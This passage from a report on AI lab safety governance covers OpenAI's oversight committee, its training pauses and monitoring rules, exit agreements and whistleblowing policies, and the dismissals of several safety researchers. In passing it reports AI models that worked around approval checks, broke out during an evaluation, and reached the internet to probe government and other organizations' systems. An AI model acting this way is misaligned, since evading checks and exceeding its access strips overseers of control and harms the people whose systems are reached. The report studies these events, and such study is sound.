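The SSC's members are part-time directors. Kolter also runs a university department, and D'Angelo runs a company. In 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. In September 2026 he and four colleagues wrote in Not For Private Gain's assessment that there was no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the business, although it had hired people to make grants.

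Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave some support to this criticism at the Musk trial when he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's oversight duties. Still, a committee without its own staff has the same problem as any board that relies on managers for information.

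Overlapping boards add a conflict of interest. All SSC members except Kolter and Christiano are also directors of the PBC. If nobody has left since 2025, these directors hold three of the SSC's five seats. They won't necessarily vote for speed, and attending both boards' meetings may make them better informed. But to stop a launch as SSC members, they might have to oppose a decision they had supported as PBC directors.

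Christiano should help with the shortage of expertise. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests, and he has evaluated frontier models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will stay on as a senior adviser to the government but will take no part in that role in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations. He can probably spot a weak test, but he has limited time and cannot do the work of a whole staff.

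The Preparedness Framework was also out of date when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025 and had committed to considering changes at least once a year. It had also planned to add safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, but according to Not For Private Gain, it had not done so by the time of the designation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company announced in August that it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023.

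OpenAI therefore had to decide what protections Astra needed while preparing to release it. Deciding this late has an advantage, because people writing standards in 2023 could not have anticipated the Hugging Face incident. But a company that sets the standard while a finished model awaits release has a strong incentive to choose one the model can meet. An SSC with its own staff could have written the standard in advance.

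An earlier dispute shows how much discretion the framework leaves OpenAI. In February 2026 the company released a model, probably GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated as high risk for cybersecurity. Casar and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI omitted some of the framework's safeguards on the grounds that the model could not work independently for long periods. OpenAI had acknowledged that it lacked good tests for that ability. The model may not have had the ability, but without good tests the company should have assumed that it did.

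### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI's conduct after these failures is the best evidence in its favor. It stopped or delayed work at least four times in 2026.

OpenAI said it paused internal use of a long-running model and rebuilt the safeguards after the model worked around approval checks. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some frontier training for two weeks, then held back a larger training run until August 28. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after another agent reached the internet. KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that this was the second pause in development in three months. On September 28, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

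Staff influenced the September 28 delay: OpenAI's own researchers raised security concerns before the release, and executives acted on them. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior. The company delayed the product in the same week as its annual developer conference.

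OpenAI doesn't credit the SSC with any of these decisions in *Path to Astra* or in Jain's statement. The committee may have pressed for them in private. If it didn't, management deserves the credit, but management can also reject the next pause as too expensive.

The procedures that OpenAI announced in August are more durable than a single pause. Automated monitors must alert safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This rule would have reversed the default on June 27, when staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation rather than to continue it. It gives ordinary employees the power to delay work and protects them from blame for using it.

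In the next incident, people seem to have acted more slowly than the rule envisaged. On September 20 a monitor detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the job ran for 2.5 hours before anyone stopped it, according to 日本時事新聞. Staff may at first have thought the alert was a false alarm, which the rule allows. If not, they took about five times as long as they should have.

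OpenAI has since automated more of the response. Under its November 18 rules, published in *Managing frontier AI risk*, if a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet, the system stops the job without waiting for a person. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The SSC oversees decisions at every stage, which partly closes the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check those decisions, so its review is apparently optional.

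The rules build on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the documents may fall well short of aviation's standards for some time. A safety case is also much less useful if it goes only to the managers who want to continue training than if a skeptical director can reject it.

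### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Most frontier companies promise some kind of internal oversight. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the features their policies share, but adds that each policy takes its own approach.

Anthropic has relied on one official more than on a committee. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy made a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving training and deployment decisions with the chief executive, and for telling the board about serious breaches. One official can act faster than a committee of part-time directors and is easier to hold accountable, but works for the chief executive. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is independent of management, but its main power is to choose directors.

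Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework lists two internal councils, the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, among the bodies that can review a plan when a model nears a dangerous threshold. Because they are internal, they resemble OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group more than the SSC. No outside authority has negotiated their powers, and there is no public record of either council delaying a release.

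Anthropic told Axios in August that its guardrails prevent misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That claim looks doubtful, because Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI's incident was arguably more serious, but the known cases don't show that Anthropic's officer or Google DeepMind's councils would have caught the early warnings sooner than OpenAI did.

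### Whether staff can reach these bodies

OpenAI's employees can report a safety concern, but they have no known right to take it to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, examined the company's reporting policy and found that safety concerns go to subject experts and senior leaders, and "potentially" to the committee. So someone other than the employee decides whether the committee's directors hear about a concern.

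The definition of a reportable safety violation is also narrow. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists breaches of law and "intentional violations" of the company's safety policies, though it invites staff to report other problems. The on-call staff who let the evaluation continue on June 27 probably made an honest mistake, so a colleague who disagreed might not have seen it as reportable misconduct.

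Staff have a clearer role in deciding which incidents become public. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, lets any employee propose disclosing an incident. If people disagree about whether to publish, the Safety Advisory Group decides, according to 日本時事新聞. An employee who disagrees with its decision has no stated right to appeal to the SSC.

Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised a route to a board member for complaints about that officer. This right was more definite than what OpenAI's employees have, but it didn't cover disagreements about whether the policy was strict enough. Google DeepMind's framework deals with models and thresholds and gives employees no comparable route to its councils. Alex Turner's proposal about the Pentagon deal did reach the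 chief executive, so a determined researcher can be heard by senior leadership without a formal right to be.

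## What contracts and company policies allow staff to say

An employee whose internal warning has no effect can leave and repeat it in public, unless a contract makes that too expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit paperwork to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised to keep quiet.

### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on May 17, 2024. In a passage Willison quotes, she reported that the agreement banned former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

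A letter in OpenAI's termination papers told departing employees that they had 60 days to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) to keep their vested units, the company's share-like form of equity. The release came with a promise not to criticize the company. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

Employers often pay departing staff for their silence, normally with something extra, such as a few months' salary. OpenAI offered people only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

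The secrecy clause hid the rest of the agreement. Most current employees had no reason to have seen it, and people who had signed it couldn't warn them without risking their shares. Only those who refused to sign were free to talk, but they had a reason to keep quiet while they hoped OpenAI would let them keep their equity. Such an arrangement could last for years, but one determined person could expose it.

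Altman apologized the day after Piper's report. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote of the threat, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Documents that Vox published four days later made this harder to believe. According to Business Insider, Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 for the company that handles OpenAI's equity, and Piper wrote that those papers gave OpenAI near-arbitrary power over former employees' shares. Jason Kwon, the executive whose account contradicted Altman's in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the documents suggested that Altman did know. His signature doesn't prove it, because chief executives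 sign many long documents written by lawyers, but the two men's signatures show that the threat was not the work of a junior human resources employee.

OpenAI never carried out the threat, but this is also a weak defense. Departing employees could not have known that it would not, and those who believed the threat had already signed.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million, which he estimated was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

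In the model of reporting, L (what the employee would lose) was therefore about $2 million, and q (the chance of losing it) must have looked close to 1, because the papers stated the penalty plainly. But Kokotajlo's choice was harder than the one in the model, where the employee has already found a hazard and can compare its seriousness with what they would lose by reporting it. A departing employee has a week or two to decide how much the right to give warnings is worth, when they may never need to use it. Most people would sensibly sign and never miss that right, but the agreement would also bind the few who later had something important to say.

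OpenAI backed down after the press coverage and promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo seems to have lost nothing in the end. His case shows that some people spoke despite a very large threat, but it doesn't show how many others stayed silent because of it.

### What OpenAI gave up and what it kept

Within a week of Piper's first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not enforce their non-disparagement terms. It also removed such terms from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company and the former employee promise not to criticize each other. OpenAI still had some of these agreements when it answered a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

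Duties of confidentiality remained. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, which its agreements still forbid current and former staff to do, except in disclosures that the law protects. (Some statutes override such contracts, and in July 2024 whistleblowers took OpenAI's old agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).)

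A former tester can now write that OpenAI released a model recklessly, but probably can't publish the confidential test results that would prove it. The company has good reasons to protect some of that information, including the national security concerns it cites. Still, readers can easily dismiss an accusation without evidence, so the freedom to criticize is less useful to insiders than it first appears.

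Like OpenAI, Anthropic had non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic publicly renounced them in July 2024.

### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from their promises, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to make four commitments:

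1. **No bans on criticism.** A company would not make or enforce agreements against criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. **An anonymous process.** Current and former staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. **Open criticism.** Staff could discuss risks in public, provided that they protected trade secrets.
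4. **No retaliation after other routes fail.** A company would not punish people who publicly shared confidential information about risks once other processes had failed.

Eleven of the letter's signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed it.

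The letter's timing fits the prediction that more people would speak once a company removed a threat. But the letter also followed the resignations of OpenAI's leading safety researchers and weeks of news coverage, either of which could have prompted it. Who signed by name is more informative than the timing. Seven people did, including Kokotajlo, while six stayed anonymous, including all four current OpenAI employees. OpenAI had stopped threatening people's vested shares by then, but these four still had jobs and future pay to lose.

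### Joshua Achiam's objection

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who later became its chief futurist, supported whistleblower protection in general but thought the letter went much too far. He argued on X that it would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right. Leaked details of a frontier model could help a criminal or a hostile government. He also thought that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected the researchers to go public afterwards. If he is right, a broad right to disclose could leave staff more excluded than before.

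A graded route answers much of this. An employee would report first to the company, then to a regulator that can keep secrets, and would go public only if both failed to act by a deadline or the danger was imminent. Few secrets would reach the public, and less would depend on the employee's judgment because anyone can check whether a deadline has passed. The signatories had already accepted part of this, agreeing that staff should begin with a confidential process once an adequate one existed. But they wanted staff to remain free to go public until then, and didn't explain who would decide whether a process was adequate. Achiam's criticism was fair on that point.

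OpenAI already follows something like a graded route in the European Union, where the law requires it. Under its January *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), staff there may be protected for speaking to the media if the company or an authority fails to act in time, if the public is in imminent danger, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. For staff elsewhere, the policy offers no such protection and lists unauthorized media leaks as misconduct.

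A graded route can also send people first to the place where they are most likely to face retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that about 75 percent of people with successful cases in 2021 had first reported internally, while internal reporters accounted for 95 percent of documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator, but the real ratio could be much lower. It is still plausible that internal reporters face more retaliation, since managers can't punish someone for a report they don't know about.

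A better reporting route would let staff choose whether to go first to the company or to a regulator. OpenAI's policy allows this, since staff may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company.

### What the companies' policies offer

The table compares the reporting policies of five companies as of June 2026, based on the companies' own documents and the assessments by AIWI and the Future of Life Institute.

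| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published? | Yes | Policy on safety framework breaches only | Only Google's general code of conduct | Summary only | No |
| Who is covered | Staff, interns and contractors; former staff in the EU | Employees and directors; apparently research partners | Employees and extended workforce | All personnel | Employees |
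| What staff may report | Misconduct and any good-faith AI safety concern | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of the code; AI safety concerns, by its own account | Breaches of law or policy; AI safety rules in preparation | Described only in a 2025 survey |
| Anonymity | Yes, and the company can reply | Yes, through an outside provider | No anonymous two-way channel found | Hotline; anonymous AI safety reports planned | No anonymous two-way channel found |
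| Outside recipients | Government bodies and Congress; the public in some EU cases | Government bodies | Government bodies; the public in some cases, by its own account | Government bodies | Government bodies, for imminent threats |
| Retaliation | Forbidden; offenders risk dismissal | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, by its own account |
| Regular counts of reports | None | None | None | None | None |

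OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from AI safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, within two business days. An investigator then collects documents and interviews people, and the person who made the report normally gets an update within 30 days. The company may check on that person again 30 to 45 days after an investigation into retaliation.

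At OpenAI, the Compliance team and subject experts review reports about AI safety, but the company explicitly does not treat this review as a formal investigation. The reviewers try to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. This could help a tester who thinks executives never saw a worrying result, but it would do little for one they had heard and overruled, because Compliance could close the matter once it found that the right people were involved. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this limit, since researchers often disagree in good faith and compliance officers are in no position to judge whether a model is safe.

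OpenAI's policy on raising concerns has improved. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the January revision at least partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the 2024 version. One recommendation concerned the role of OpenAI's legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticized the earlier arrangement because the lawyers who received complaints would also have to defend the company against them. The compliance team now coordinates the reports, but AIWI could not tell how independent that team is of the lawyers and executives.

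AIWI also doubted that employees could enforce the ban on retaliation in court where no statute protected them. Most of OpenAI's staff are at-will employees, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. The policy's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee who got a bad review after raising a concern would have to show that the review was dishonest.

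Anthropic has published less, but AIWI credited it for acting without pressure from a scandal or a regulator, and for promising to monitor how well its system works. Under the version of its policy published in December 2025, complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, went to the company's president, who is a co-founder of Anthropic, as is Kaplan. The company expanded its reporting channels in 2026, but the Future of Life Institute still gave it 0 out of 10 on whether it had a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. An employee who thought the founders had agreed to hide a breach would therefore do better to contact a regulator.

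Meta is writing new rules for reports about catastrophic risk and breaches of its safety framework. Every report will reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who can act on it but may also have made the decisions an employee wants to question.

### What the scorecard can tell outsiders

The Future of Life Institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of a good reporting policy. The overall scores, each an average of five category scores, were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. The order of the top three means little, because only 0.3 points separate Anthropic from OpenAI, and changing a single feature from 0 to 10 would move a company's overall score by 0.25 to 0.5 points.

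Two of OpenAI's scores also look wrong, though the errors cancel out. The company got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes a hotline that lets it reply to anonymous reporters. It got 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no commitment to one in the policy.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it, and some scores are based mainly on the companies' own answers. Google gets full marks for protecting public disclosures but has published no policy that would let outsiders check this. OpenAI told the institute that it fully protects disclosures to outsiders when internal channels fail. The institute's question listed regulators, journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outsiders, but OpenAI mentioned only government agencies in its explanatory note. The institute gave OpenAI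 5 out of 10 for protecting public disclosure.

The larger differences in score are more reliable. xAI described a non-public policy in the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) but didn't answer the 2026 survey, which partly explains its low score. All nine companies scored 0 for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work, which would include tracking the outcomes of reports, cases of retaliation and how satisfied the people who reported were.

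### What surveys of staff show

No sound survey measures how far staff at frontier AI companies trust these channels. The most promising attempt is an anonymous AIWI survey open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate reports. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. AIWI was still recruiting participants in June 2026, and no findings, sample size or response rate are public.

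AIWI plans to recruit partly through channels where it can check people's identities, and to include questions that only someone inside these companies could answer. That should keep out most impostors, but it won't make the sample representative. People with a grievance have more reason to take part, while those most afraid of their employer may stay away. If AIWI doesn't know how many people saw the invitation, it also can't calculate a response rate.

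Some insiders told AIWI in earlier interviews that they did not know about or understand their company's reporting system, and one felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Others expected a report to achieve nothing or to make their working lives harder. These answers suggest that both fear and a sense of futility discourage reporting, but they can't show how common either is.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent said they feared an industry blacklist and 40 percent said they feared losing equity or vesting. If the 40 percent refers only to people who had kept quiet, about a third of all respondents had stayed silent partly over equity.

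The survey is at most a hint that equity still discourages people from speaking up, because its sampling method is unknown. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the headline figure would include someone who did not object to an exaggerated sales claim. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier companies.

The companies could use an anonymous survey to find out whether staff feel able to raise safety concerns without fear. The Future of Life Institute's standard for good practice includes such a survey, with at least 70 percent agreeing that they can. Its records for the nine companies list no such survey.

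### Policies and practice

Meta's written policy scored almost as well as those of the three leading companies, but Meta has been enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, an emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote her memoir or disparage the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. Wynn-Williams was not an AI safety researcher, and Meta can fairly point out that she signed the agreement. But a Meta researcher deciding whether to speak publicly will probably pay more attention to that fine than to the code of conduct.

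A policy can also support both sides of a dispute. OpenAI's policy forbids both retaliation and the unauthorized disclosure of confidential information. The company dismissed three safety researchers in the fall of 2026, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives conflicting accounts of whether the dismissals were retaliation or a response to unauthorized disclosure.

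Outsiders would learn more about practice from published figures than from another revision of the rules. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual statistics on internal reports, according to the Future of Life Institute, and AIWI notes that Anthropic once shared some informally in a review with METR. The total alone would be ambiguous, because a company with three reports a year may have few problems or few employees who trust the system. It would also help to know what share of reporters stayed anonymous, how many later complained of retaliation, and how often a report changed a decision. If OpenAI received 40 AI safety reports in a year and 35 were anonymous, that would probably mean its staff were afraid. Stronger protection from retaliation would not fix the problem if most people gave their names but none of the reports changed anything.

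## What individual cases show about staff who objected

Because there are no published figures on internal reports, most evidence about how companies treat objectors comes from individual disputes. Some of the best-known disputes involve seven people, one at Google and six at OpenAI.

| Who left, and when | Concern | Raised with | Company's account of the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, December 2020 | Harms of large language models; an order to withdraw a paper about them | Managers; an internal mailing list | It accepted her resignation |
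| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, April 2024 | Weak protection against foreign spies | Colleagues, executives and directors | It dismissed him for leaking information |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Too little computing power and attention for safety research | Company leaders | He resigned, and OpenAI agreed that it had more to do |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Erotic conversations in ChatGPT | Colleagues | It dismissed her for sex discrimination, which she denies |
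| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, reported October 2026 | The pace of AI development and people's ability to monitor models | Executives and directors, by Balesni's account; the public, on X | It dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information |

### Timnit Gebru's paper

Gebru helped lead Google's research on AI ethics. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the harms of large language models, including the energy they use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She replied that she would do so on certain conditions, such as learning who had reviewed the paper, and that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent an internal group an email criticizing Google's record on diversity. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and cited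 the email as a reason not to wait.

Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran the company's AI research, told staff that the paper went to review at very short notice and ignored relevant work. Neither side disputes the order to withdraw the paper, the conditions or the email. Much of the correspondence became public, so outsiders know more about this dispute than about most others, but they still can't tell whether Google would have kept her if she had sent only the conditions or only the email.

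Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, which shows how an alleged breach of company rules can also be an act of protest.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to keep very capable AI under human control. In April 2024 the company dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was not clear what information the two had allegedly leaked.

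Two months later Aschenbrenner gave his own account on a podcast. He had argued in a memo that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its secrets, and after a security incident he sent the memo to some of the directors. He said the company formally warned him for sharing it and, when it dismissed him, told him the memo was a major reason. He said the "leak" was a document on preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

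Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he raised his concerns with the board and that the company later dismissed him. Izmailov's dismissal slightly supports OpenAI's account, because he lost his job too, though he is not known to have written to the directors. But OpenAI may also have had a motive unrelated to either document. The Decoder describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman five months before the dismissal.

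The alleged warning matters more for safety governance than the dismissal. If OpenAI reprimanded an employee for writing to directors, anyone who heard about it had a reason not to write to them. A dated copy of the warning would show whether it happened, but not why the employee lost his job eight months or a year later.

### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike's first post about his resignation read only "I resigned", Fortune (2024) reported that week.

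Leike explained himself a few days later, writing that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) quoted those words again that October, after he had joined Anthropic. He also wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Press reports said the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Altman replied, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

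Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what it promised. In a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), senators asked whether the company would honor a commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on AI safety research. The promise in the announcement was narrower, covering 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 a few years later, the original promise would amount to 20 units and the senators' version to 200. Altman then said that at least 20 percent would go to safety efforts across the whole company. This could include work on ChatGPT's everyday safeguards, which the Superalignment team didn't do.

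Leike's case involves no accusation of retaliation. He was senior and had direct access to the company's leaders, and by his account they heard him and kept choosing other priorities. Protection from dismissal would not have helped him. His complaint is also the easiest of the seven to check, because OpenAI must have records of how much computing power his team requested and how much it received.

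He was one of several people who left around the same time. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had left the same year, and around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had gone by August, according to Fortune's October article. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had more influence over what could be published. He said he couldn't speak for everyone who had left. These departures fit the prediction that fear and frustration spread among colleagues, but a shift toward products could also have led each person to leave independently.

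### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president in charge of product policy, opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported her dismissal in February 2026, she doubted that OpenAI could keep such material away from teenagers. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her exit was unrelated to any concern she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

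OpenAI dismissed her after she objected, but that sequence proves very little. Outsiders would also need to know when the colleague complained, and whether anyone who opposed her on adult mode took part in the investigation. OpenAI has a decent reason not to publish this, because the complaint involves another employee, whose privacy the company should protect whether the complaint was strong or weak.

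### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). All three had posted on X in September in favor of slowing frontier development or about other safety concerns. According to a letter they later published, Wang had coined the term "pacing" for such a slowdown.

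Each of them described a different conversation.

- **Korbak** said the company's head of safety told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him, and a security guard then walked him out. The only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI gave him no examples and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** said he learned in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denies ever sharing any.
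- **Wang** said the company dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had received access to the mailbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive "within minutes".

On October 8, the fired safety researchers published a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied being the source of an article in The Information about design choices that made OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor, and denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that its rules "were being developed in real time."

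In their letter, the dismissed staff asked OpenAI to give outside safety auditors a permanent place in the company, keep its models monitorable, and let its safety researchers continue talking openly with outsiders. They did not ask for their jobs back. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see.

OpenAI responded the next day that the three researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that its investigation had found more than they had disclosed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's denial that it dismisses anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader praised the three and agreed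 with their recommendations. OpenAI said it was close to signing contracts with outside assessors.

The company did not say which policies the researchers had broken. Bot Mutiny notes that the company did not answer TechCrunch's direct question about this. The replies that reached the press came from the company and the research leader, not from any of the three bodies the researchers had written to.

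More details came out later in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, recounts that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, METR's partner in the investigation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs.

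People who work in security often use disappearing messages to protect secrets, though the messages can look suspicious. Once deleted, they can't help OpenAI prove a leak or help the researchers clear themselves.

Both accounts could be honest, since the rules were still under development. Suppose Korbak explained part of a model's design to METR because the evaluators couldn't interpret the model's records without knowing it. He might see this as his job, while a security officer who had approved sharing only the records might see a breach. This possibility fits Wang's case poorly, because the dispute there is over a mailbox, not over what evaluators may know.

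OpenAI also had a serious reason to worry about secrets. The Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. The arrest has no known connection to the three researchers, but it may have led OpenAI to treat an unexplained private chat more harshly than it otherwise would have.

### Reactions and inquiries

On October 29, Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why he considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and urged him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Their letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. Unlike a subpoena, the letter can't force OpenAI to hand over documents.

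California's attorney general issued a subpoena to OpenAI in the week of the dismissals, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. But *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes the California subpoena as part of a cybersecurity inquiry, not an employment one. According to Bot Mutiny, no outside review had tested either side's account by October 11, and October's press coverage mentions no lawsuit by the researchers.

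People outside the company disagreed about what the three had a right to do. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI, reserved judgment on the dismissals because nobody had said what information was involved. According to Nolan, Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to private safety organizations and thought the law "probably shouldn't" protect them. METR declined to comment to NPR.

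Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, and two advocates for whistleblowers were much more critical. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), they pointed out that OpenAI's president had signed the White House accord on outside evaluators two days before the dismissals. In their view, the company had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it.

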